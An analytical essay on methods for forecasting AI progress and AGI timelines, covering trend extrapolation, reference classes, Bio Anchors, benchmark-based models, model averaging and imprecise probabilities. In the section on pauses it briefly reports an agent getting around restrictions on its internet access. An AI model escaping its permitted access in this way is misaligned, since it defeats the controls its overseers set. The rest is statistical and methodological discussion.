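Forecasters have often expected steady trends to flatten just after the latest data point. Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares solar power installations with successive projections in the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report by the International Energy Agency. Year after year, the projections showed new installations levelling off or falling slightly, while actual installations kept growing. The agency says its scenarios show the results of given policies and are not predictions, but that explains a single miss better than a long series of misses in the same direction.

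The record available to the agency supported the opposite conclusion. In Lafond and colleagues' data, solar production grew by an average of about 37% a year over four decades. A forecaster could have extended that growth without a theory of energy policy.

Alexander gives a similar example from the United Nations, which kept projecting that the fall in birth rates would slow. In most of the countries concerned, it continued at the same pace.

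Both examples support extending trends, but he also mentions a trend that stopped. The airspeed record rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when a single flight put it 19 years ahead of that trend. AI Impacts puts the growth after that at 129 miles per hour a year. Twenty years at that pace would have added almost 2,600 miles per hour, but the record was only about 2,200 miles per hour in 1976, and nobody has broken it since. The engines had reached their limit, and no government or company had enough reason to pay for better ones. Lindy's law would not have predicted the stop, since the record had been rising for 73 years.

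Solar power and airspeed are single cases picked to make a point, the first that exponential trends continue and the second that they plateau. Farmer and Lafond provide better evidence with their thousands of forecasts, because they chose technologies by the availability of data and applied one rule to all of them. Their results support extending the trend, with wide error bars and some suspicion that progress will be slower after a decade.

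### Choosing the class to suit the answer

The usual argument for the outside view is that people who study the details of their own project are overconfident about it. The curriculum team was far too optimistic, even though one member already knew how similar teams had done. Farmer and Lafond report that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. AI companies also have reasons to believe in rapid progress, including the need to attract investors, so a check that doesn't depend on their judgement is valuable.

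Critics of the outside view object that a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the right reference class. Someone who expects AGI soon can cite solar power and transistors, while someone who doubts it can cite airspeed and nuclear electricity, and both can use accurate figures. Forecasters can limit this freedom by naming the class before looking up its base rate and by reporting the results for rival classes, but they will often know roughly what those base rates are before they choose.

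A better safeguard is to check how much the answer depends on which cases are chosen. When Farmer and Lafond removed various technologies from their collection, their main results barely changed. Their finding that forecast errors grow with time therefore doesn't depend on a few favourable cases, though it does depend on their decision to study only technologies that improved. Base rates for AGI depend heavily on the choice. Even Davidson's preferred class alone could support a first-year chance anywhere from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,000.

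Even a carefully chosen reference class can fail to predict outcomes outside all historical precedent, as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges despite strongly favouring the outside view. AGI would be such an outcome. AI time horizons have already grown faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection improved, so the collection's average rate of progress is a poor guide to AI's. A forecaster who moved her estimate towards that average would have to predict an immediate and drastic slowdown solely because other technologies, such as chemicals, got cheaper slowly. She has a much better reason to use the collection's error sizes, because the shocks in METR's short series are about as large as one would expect from other fast-moving technologies.

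## When the process behind the trend changes

Farmer and Lafond allow for good and bad years in their error bars, but they assume that whatever drives progress stays the same. A new way of training models, a shortage of chips or a decision to stop development could change it, and then past forecast errors would be a poor guide to future ones. Some philosophers have argued that nobody can foresee such changes.

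### Predicting an invention

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean making it. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub. That description is itself the invention of the wheel, so the prediction can no longer come true.

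This rules out predicting how an invention will work, but not predicting what people will be able to do with it. The same forecaster could have predicted that people would one day move heavier loads over longer distances. Someone who extended the trend in solar prices in 1980 didn't need to know how later factories would make the panels, and METR didn't need to know which training methods would produce the next few doublings when it extended its time-horizon trend in 2025.

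Such forecasts work only if inventions keep arriving about as fast as before and someone has thought to measure the ability being forecast. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reprints a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. A forecaster in 2016 had no useful series to extend for most of these, so Popper's argument applies more strongly to them than to time horizons today.

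### The kink of 2024

Forecasters can also struggle to recognise a change that has already happened. Suppose the doubling time of horizons suddenly falls from 196 days to 131. Three months later, horizons are only 17% above the old trend. After a year they are 1.9 times the old trend, which is still within the likely error of a single METR estimate. Only two or three record-setting models may have come out by then.

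Epoch AI tested for a break in its Capabilities Index using the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a single straight line, and then two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible break dates. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. Before that date, the index rose by 8.3 points a year. After it, the index rose by 15.5 points a year, an increase of 85% that Epoch's summary rounds to 90%.

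Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the break. By Epoch's calculation from BIC, the data are 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one. That would raise a prior 20% chance of a break to 59%, and a 50% chance to 85%. These figures may be too high, because choosing the best of many dates gives the two lines more freedom to fit noise than one extra parameter would.

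Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and its interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those fell within about three months, with scores ranging from 104 to 119, so there is very little data for estimating the earlier slope. Epoch says its conclusions don't change much without the models from before 2023, but removing them leaves even fewer points before the break.

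Later models are better evidence because they had no influence on the choice of date. Gemini 3 Pro, the last record in the test, scores 153.1 in a later edition of Epoch AI's index. The best model would have reached about 157.7 by 9 June 2026 if the old pace had returned, or 161.7 at the faster pace. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, so the faster pace had evidently lasted two years.

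The cause and date of the change are less clear. The later edition dates it to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and estimates that reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year and other models by six. Epoch found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Across three measures (the index, METR's horizons and a new index of mathematics), separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But on each measure, some smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well. A forecaster who assumes a single break would extend the new line, while one who assumes smooth acceleration would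 expect progress to keep speeding up. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a method with one breakpoint may be poorly suited to real accelerations.

Progress on the fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, didn't speed up. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions companies haven't been training them for. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

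The agreement between Epoch's index and METR's horizons would be weaker evidence if both had the same flaw. Benchmark designers choose tasks with current models in mind. METR, for instance, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Both measures also rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark, and a company can use any such task for reinforcement learning. If companies began training intensively on such tasks in 2024, both series would speed up, even if models improved no faster at other work. Epoch makes a similar point about its three accelerating measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. The speed-up on those tasks is probably real, but the two series can't show how far it extends to other work.

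### Biological anchors

A causal model forecasts the inputs to AI progress, such as money, chips and better algorithms, and uses them to predict capability. A forecaster who expects spending to slow can then estimate the effect on capability before it appears in test scores.

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, is the best-known example. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her method had four steps:

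1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, and weighted them by plausibility.
2. Forecast how much computation developers will be able to afford, from chip prices and their willingness to spend.
3. Forecast how quickly better algorithms will reduce the computation needed. Together with the previous step, this gives "effective compute".
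4. Find the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement.

Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI in her Bio Anchors report was about 2050. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Scott Alexander looked for the step that had gone wrong, using John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with Epoch's data. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she expected.

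Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, which found a 44-fold gain in seven years, or about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like that one, whereas nobody had a transformative AI to practise on. She also said that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of her forecast. The image test was an easy task, and later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

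Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth, the time needed is 12 divided by the logarithm (base 10) of the yearly growth factor:

| Growth assumed | Effective compute per year | Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| The same, with algorithms improving by 70% a year | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Epoch's figures | 10.7-fold | 12 |

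Using the study's figure unchanged would have removed less than half of the error. By comparison, a tenfold mistake in the computation required moves the date by only one or two years. Alexander finds that dropping all but the most plausible of the biological guesses barely changes the result, although critics had concentrated on the strangest ones.

Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typically forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had called it overconfident because it used single fixed values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. Giving each input a range would have widened the forecast and might have shown how much it depended on the value for algorithmic progress.

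A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests instead that social pressure may have favoured a respectable date, and that Cotra would then have adjusted some other input if she had got algorithmic progress right. The commenter points out that when she later shortened her forecast, she made about five changes, none of which was simply to raise the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that she had little freedom over that input because only one suitable study existed. That is a good defence of the input, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model was equally constrained.

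Eliezer Yudkowsky had made an objection closer to Popper's. He expected some new method to make the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened. But Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner, so the forecast date should be earlier. Here he was predicting that someone would invent a better method, without predicting what it would be.

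Crox put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030 for AGI. Alexander says this matches current opinion, but agreement with current opinion is a weak test of a forecast. The data show that Cotra's growth rate was wrong. Nobody yet knows whether her estimate of the computation required was right.

### How hard is the next doubling?

By the end of 2025, forecasters could use a benchmark trend instead of comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses METR's time horizons to estimate when they will be long enough for an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The estimated date is later if growth in computation or hiring slows, and earlier if AI speeds up research or each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

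The model then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill its makers call research taste. From there it simulates AI improving itself. Better taste speeds up research, but good ideas get harder to find. With median settings and no help from extra computation or better coding, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

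With Eli Lifland's settings, the model's median for the Automated Coder is late 2030. His own median is mid-2032, mainly because he allows for model errors and data shortages, and his 90th percentile is 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also helped make the model, reports that switching from an accelerating trend to an exponential one delays his date by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the date becomes 2030.

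According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the setting for how much harder or easier each doubling becomes can by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A simplified calculation shows why. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 42 minutes in November 2025, gives the first doubling five months, and leaves out the rest of the model:

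| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 80% horizon reaches one month | 80% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less | April 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 5% less | September 2028 | End of 2030 |
| The same | March 2029 | Mid-2033 |
| 5% more | October 2029 | Early 2038 |

The setting changes the forecast by about a year and a half if an Automated Coder needs only a one-month horizon, and by more than eight years if it needs 125 years, as Lifland estimates. Kokotajlo isn't sure whether the requirement is nearer a month or a century. A physicist who commented on the model at the AI Futures Project suggested that ten years would already be superhuman, because an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software spends only ten years on it. No test has tasks long enough to show which horizon is required.

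The forecast also depends on the model's structure. With median settings, the newer model predicts a superhuman coder about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. About two of those years come from AI having a smaller effect on research. The older model ignored diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. The developers say that correcting their modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

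Thomas Kwa of METR responded by reducing the model's 33 parameters to eight and leaving out time horizons altogether. He forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. Human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers and C is computation, while α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computation help. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. His parameter ranges are educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His model doesn't give probabilities for these two exceptions, so a forecaster has to estimate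 them separately.

### If computation slows down

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine one such wall. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that efficiency improves only through experiments, which also use computation. After a short adjustment, efficiency grows in proportion to the computation spent on experiments:

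growth rate of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental computation

Here λ measures how much experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Horizons and computation both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, and the relation between horizon and effective compute continues, it follows that

growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of computation

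for some constant c. If the growth rate of computation halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The second delay is longer because 80% horizons start shorter, so more of the doublings needed to reach one month fall in the slow period.

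As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share algorithms but differ in training computation. Horizons rose with computation along roughly the same straight line in both families when plotted on logarithmic scales. The line explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had divided computation between model size and data. The trend showed signs of flattening among the largest models, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The researchers don't consider the test decisive.

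The acceleration of 2024 is a problem for the theory, which assumes that horizons grow steadily. If growth in horizons sped up and growth in computation didn't, something else must have contributed, and it could do so again. The proportional slowdown is still a useful warning, because anyone who extends METR's line to 2033 is also assuming that computation will keep growing at its past rate until then.

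### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues treat computation as the only limit on research, so AI systems that do research can't speed up progress in their model. That assumption may already be wrong, because METR assessed Anthropic and found that progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their work. According to Globaia, METR's estimate is higher than the figure Anthropic published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Globaia also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computation between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions from it. METR's estimate therefore doesn't suggest that Anthropic was exaggerating, but it still depended on what Anthropic chose to share.

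Kwa's formula shows why such claims are hard to convert into a forecast. Under his ranges, α, the exponent on labour, is between about 0.1 and 0.35. If α is 0.2 and AI lets the staff do twice as much work, research output rises by 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). AI would have to let them do 32 times as much work to double output through labour alone. METR measured progress on an index of benchmarks, which isn't the same as research output. Still, the size of the gain it measured suggests that labour matters more than Kwa assumed, that AI helps in ways his formula leaves out, or that more of the gain came from spending than METR believes.

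Estimates for a later stage, when AI can do all AI research, are even less certain because nobody has observed such a system. The research group Forethought modelled what would happen to software progress at that point. Using surveys, a list of possible gains and a simple economic formula, it estimated that progress would initially be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

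A forecaster can also count AI's help with research twice. If AI was already helping researchers in 2025 and 2026, the recent trend includes part of its contribution. Extending that trend and then adding the full effect of AI's help would make the predicted date too early.

### Pauses and unreleased models

Developers can also slow progress on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it was pausing tool-use training for its most capable models. A few days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

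A two-week halt is too short to appear in the data. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would leave horizons 7% lower than they would have been. A six-month halt across the whole industry would leave them lower by a factor of 2.6, which METR could probably detect after several releases.

When a company withholds a finished model, public scores flatten even if progress inside the company continues, and they may jump when it releases the next model. A forecaster who uses only public models could mistake the flat scores for a plateau in capability and the jump for a breakthrough.

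The older data contain little information about how often this will happen. OpenAI acted because of what its models had done or might do, so pauses may become more common as models become more capable, but competition could just as easily make them rarer. A forecaster can at least estimate the chance of a slowdown separately from the chance of AGI with and without one. Suppose she thinks a serious slowdown is 30% likely, and gives AGI by 2032 a 20% chance if it happens and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

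### Trends against mechanisms

Erdil argues that forecasters rely too much on what AI can already do. In an influential 2013 study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules, an assumption that deep learning soon disproved. Later, economists described AI as a prediction machine, just before models began to write and draw.

Erdil's recent example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output in ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks exposed to language models, assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and applied a modest saving to each. Erdil accepts this as an estimate of what slightly better language models would add, but objects that it leaves out the tasks AI can't do now and will be doing after ten years.

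For such tasks, Erdil would start from a comparison with the brain. Training runs have already passed the 10^24 operations that a brain performs in 30 years, but developers lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that they had used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations searching for one, and that evolution used at most 10^45. He considers the search equally likely to succeed within each factor of ten in between. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they cover three of at least fifteen factors of ten, which gives up to a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in his model.

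This again applies the principle of indifference. Spreading belief evenly over the number of operations, rather than its logarithm, would make the chance almost zero. Erdil thinks 10% is too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation, but he doesn't say by how much.

In the comments on his retrospective, Alexander defends relying on trends, citing transistors, solar panels and American economic output. Cotra's report partly supports him, because her forecasts of spending and chip prices held up, and her least accurate input was a rate she had reasoned should be lower than the measured one. But the measured rate was also far too low, because it came from the wrong task.

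Frey, Osborne and Acemoglu misjudged which tasks AI would be able to do, not how fast it would improve at tasks it could already partly do. Like most of the failures Erdil cites, theirs weren't failures of a fitted trend. Erdil says extrapolation is often the more reliable method for predicting how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already partly do. METR's horizons are a good basis for forecasting performance on software tasks like those in its suite. They are a much weaker basis for forecasting visual computer use, where METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, and a forecast of AGI has to cover that work as well.

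## Combining models into one probability

A forecaster who has fitted several curves can give a planner a single probability by assigning each model a weight and averaging their forecasts. If she reports only the forecast from her favourite curve, she hides her doubt about whether it is the right one.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging treats the choice of model as one more unknown. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the candidate models and y is the data, then

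P(event | y) = Σ P(event | Mₖ, y) × P(Mₖ | y)

Each model's weight, P(Mₖ | y), is its posterior probability from Bayes' rule, so a model gains weight if it made the observed data more probable than the other models did. Davidson updated the weights on his trial definitions this way.

To update the weights, the forecaster needs the probability of the data under each model. She gets it by averaging the data's probability over every parameter value the model allows, weighted by her prior. The result can depend heavily on that prior. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 hardly changes the estimate but cuts the model's posterior probability roughly tenfold. Similarly, a forecaster who widened her prior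 for how sharply an accelerating curve bends could greatly reduce that model's weight while barely changing its forecast dates.

The law of total variance shows how much of the combined uncertainty comes from disagreement between models. If model k has weight wₖ and gives a quantity a mean of μₖ and a standard deviation of σₖ, and μ is the weighted average of the means, then

total variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

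The first sum is the average uncertainty within the models, and the second is the variance between them. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gave dates for a one-month time horizon under each curve. The saturating curve almost never reaches that horizon, so it is left out here. With half the weight on the linear curve and a quarter each on the quadratic and the power law, the mean date is around the beginning of May 2028. The standard deviation is 6.3 months, compared with 3.6 months for the linear curve alone. Slightly over half of the variance comes from disagreement between the curves.

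### A one-month horizon by the end of 2028

Now suppose the forecaster includes the saturating curve and wants the chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2028. She gives the linear curve a weight of 40% and each of the others 20%.

She needs a probability from each curve, but the reanalysis gives only mean dates and 95% intervals. She can approximate the part of each interval after the mean as half of a normal distribution. The linear curve has a mean of September 2028 and an upper limit eight months later, so one standard deviation is about 4.1 months. The end of 2028 is 3.5 months after the mean, which gives a probability of 80%.

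| Curve | Weight | Chance by the end of 2028 | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 80% | 32 |
| Quadratic | 20% | 99% | 20 |
| Power law | 20% | 97% | 19 |
| Saturating | 20% | about 0% | 0 |

The total is 71%. Other weights give these results:

| Linear | Quadratic | Power law | Saturating | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 69% |
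| 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 64% |
| 0% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 89% |
| 30% | 15% | 15% | 40% | 53% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 36% |

If the other three curves keep their relative weights, the combined probability is 0.89 × (1 − w), where w is the weight on saturation, so raising w from zero to 60% lowers the probability by 53 points. With w held at 20%, moving the other 80% from the linear curve to the quadratic raises it by only 15 points.

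The law of total variance leads to the same conclusion. If the event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, 65% of the variance in the original example is between curves, and 95% of the between-curve variance comes from the split between saturation and the other curves. The remaining 35% of the total is within curves, mostly because the linear curve's mean date is close to the deadline.

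The debate over whether growth is exponential or accelerating matters little for this forecast. Even a forecaster convinced that growth will eventually be faster than exponential has to estimate how likely it is to stall first.

The 20% weight on saturation has to be the probability of a ceiling below about 170 hours, or of one close enough above it to delay the crossing past 2028. Hardly anyone thinks horizons can double forever, but a ceiling of 10,000 hours would not stop them from reaching a month by 2028. It is hard to tell from early data where a ceiling lies, so the saturating curve's forecast depends on its priors. In the reanalysis, AI coding assistants chose the priors, and the author thought they looked reasonable.

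Later results can rule out the lowest ceilings. The reanalysis used models released up to December 2025, and METR has since estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Suppose the saturating curve had given such a result a 10% chance and the other curves had given it 50%. The weight on saturation would fall from 20% to about 5%, and the chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2028 would rise to 85%. But a curve with a ceiling of 100 hours would have predicted 16 hours nearly as well as an exponential does, and it would never reach a month. A forecaster who had such ceilings in mind should lower her weight on saturation by less.

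### Why predictive scores can't settle the weights

The four curves' scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points. Each score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a curve gave to the actual results, so a six-point gap means one curve made those results e⁶, or about 400, times as probable as another did. Converting the scores directly into weights would almost eliminate the weaker curve. The three-point gap in the fit that included older AI models corresponds to a ratio of only 20 to 1.

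Neither ratio is reliable. Vehtari's *Cross-validation FAQ* (2020) treats a gap of less than four points as small and advises comparing a larger gap with its standard error. But *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) shows that the usual standard error is often too small. The paper finds it least trustworthy when the models make similar predictions, when they fit badly because of outliers, or when there are fewer than about 100 observations.

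The curves make similar predictions for the AI models tested so far. The number of observations is harder to judge because METR's thousands of task results come from only a few AI models, and the number of models is what matters for the shape of the trend.

The test may also be a poor measure of how well the curves forecast. It usually hides one task result at a time, so GPT-5's other results show how capable GPT-5 is, and predicting the missing one barely requires a trend. Sivula and colleagues note that when the goal is to predict the future of a time series, the test can hide all the later data instead. For time horizons, this would mean fitting the curves to models released up to some date and predicting the performance of every later model. That would be a fairer test, but with so few models it could compare the curves only on forecasts a year or two ahead.

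Sivula and colleagues say that when two models predict almost equally well, we are unlikely to lose much by choosing either. This is reassuring when predicting more data like the data already collected. It doesn't help with a forecast for 2028, because the curves agree up to the end of 2025 and separate afterwards.

Bayesian model averaging has a further problem when none of the candidate models is true, which statisticians call the M-open setting. With enough data, it puts all its weight on the candidate closest to the truth, even if several are almost as close. If one wrong model makes each result 1% more probable than another wrong model does, it makes a set of 1,000 results about 20,000 times as probable. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) raises this concern about averaging models written by an AI, since there is no reason to expect any of them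 to be true. There is surely no reason to expect it of four simple curves used to model a whole industry either.

Yao and colleagues recommend a method called stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast predict best:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × P(yᵢ | the other data, Mₖ) )

Stacking can give weight to two imperfect models if each does well where the other does badly. Korenblit, a data science student, used it in a comment on the reanalysis to compare a straight line with a line that bends in early 2024. The bent line got 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win". Stacking weights measure how useful a model is in the mixture, not how likely it is to be true, so the 64% isn't the probability that the trend broke. The weights also depend only on data already collected, so they provide little evidence about a ceiling that horizons haven't approached.

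The choice of which curves to include also affects the probabilities. At least four of the eight types of curve that Epoch AI compared accelerate smoothly, so equal weights would give smooth acceleration a probability of at least 50% before anyone looked at the data. In the example above, the quadratic and the power law both accelerate and predict similar dates, so a weight of 20% on each puts 40% on acceleration. A forecaster can avoid this by dividing her probability first among slowing, steady and accelerating growth, and then among the curves of each kind. Yao and colleagues would ideally replace separate models with a larger one that includes them all as special cases. The power law already includes the straight line as a special case, but the forecaster would still need a prior for how much the curve bends.

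### Pooling experts

Averaging also works for people's forecasts. The simplest method is to average the probabilities. Another is to convert them to odds and take the geometric mean, which is the same as averaging the log odds.

The two methods give similar answers unless someone is close to certain. Suppose three experts give a one-month horizon by the end of 2028 probabilities of 90%, 50% and 1%. The average probability is 47%. The odds are 9, 1 and 1/99, and their geometric mean is 0.45, which is a probability of 31%. If the most sceptical expert had said zero, the pooled odds would also be zero, whatever the others thought. Averaging odds is therefore a bad way to combine the four curves, because the saturating curve would make the result zero regardless of the other three. Averaging probabilities suits rival models, because if one of them is right, the weighted average is the correct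 probability for someone who doesn't know which.

Unlike averaging probabilities, taking the geometric mean of the odds gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and both see a result that they agree is four times as likely if the event is coming. They move to 31% and 80%, which average 55%. Averaging their original probabilities first gives 30%, which the same evidence raises to 63%. Combining their odds gives 57% in either order. However, when odds are combined this way, the probabilities for separate years may not add up to the probability for the whole period.

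Both methods always give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be too cautious. Suppose two experts start from 10%, and each then finds evidence that raises their probability to 30%. If they found the same evidence, the combined forecast should stay at 30%. If their evidence is independent, each piece multiplies the odds by about 3.9, and together they raise the probability to 62%. We therefore need to know how much the experts' evidence overlaps before we treat their agreement as confirmation.

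In AI forecasting, they have often read the same things. METR's time horizons underlie the reanalysis, the *AI 2027* model, its successor and the forecasts of a computation slowdown. If n forecasts have equally large errors and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasts are worth 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth less than 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, so 0.6 is only an illustration.

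Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They think this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal, but warn that all the methods share significant limitations. The methods are probably less independent than this implies, since survey respondents and market traders can read the same benchmark charts and one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Pooling those people's forecasts therefore mostly averages their priors.

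### Refusing to give a single number

Some philosophers and statisticians think a forecaster with this little evidence shouldn't have a single probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the chances or can measure them, as with dice, from uncertainty, where they can't. Someone asking when AGI will arrive faces the second kind, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

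The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of imprecise probabilities, in which a belief has a lower and an upper value. The lower value is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper value is the least she would accept for selling one. At prices in between, she needn't buy or sell. The philosopher James Joyce argues that thin evidence rules out some probabilities without singling out one of the rest, so the belief it supports is a set of probabilities. A person who picked one from the set would be claiming knowledge she doesn't have.

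Joseph Halpern made a similar complaint in his review of Davidson's report. With a single probability, heads gets one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias, even though we know much more about the fair one. A defender of single probabilities can reply that the difference appears once we toss the coins. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is still one half for the fair coin, but 11/12 for the other under Laplace's rule. That reply accounts for learning, but leaves open how to choose the prior for the unknown coin.

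Halpern was more concerned with how to make decisions using a set of probabilities. Choosing the action with the highest expected value requires a single probability, so someone with a set needs another rule. He prefers to minimise regret, the difference between what an action yields and what the best available action would have yielded, giving more weight to the more credible probabilities.

Davidson replied with an example. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally credible views give a probability of 0 that AGI is near, and the fifth gives a probability of 1. Investing then has an expected value of 3/5, less than the 1 from not investing, so a person maximising expected value doesn't invest. The greatest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so a person minimising their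 greatest regret invests.

If the view that AGI is near is less than half as credible as the others, its weighted regret falls below 1 and Halpern's rule also recommends not investing. Davidson said he wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis, and that comparing decision rules would have required him to specify actions and their payoffs.

### An open set and a bounded one

If the set of probabilities includes every possible weighting of the four curves, the chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2028 ranges from zero, with all the weight on saturation, to 99%, with all of it on the quadratic.

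Suppose an agency can spend $10 million on preparations that would prevent a $15 million loss if AI reaches a one-month horizon by then. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above two thirds, so at 71% the agency should go ahead. With the open set, the answer depends on the decision rule:

- A rule that requires every probability in the set to favour the same action gives no answer.
- A rule that minimises the worst expected loss favours preparing, because not preparing could have an expected loss of $14.85 million.
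- A rule that minimises the greatest expected regret favours doing nothing. Preparing would waste $10 million if the chance is zero, while not preparing costs at most $4.85 million more than preparing would have.

New evidence wouldn't help, because the set includes someone who is certain of saturation, and Bayes' rule can never change a weight of 100%. For a similar reason, a forecaster who used Norton's set of all possible priors would learn nothing from decades without AGI.

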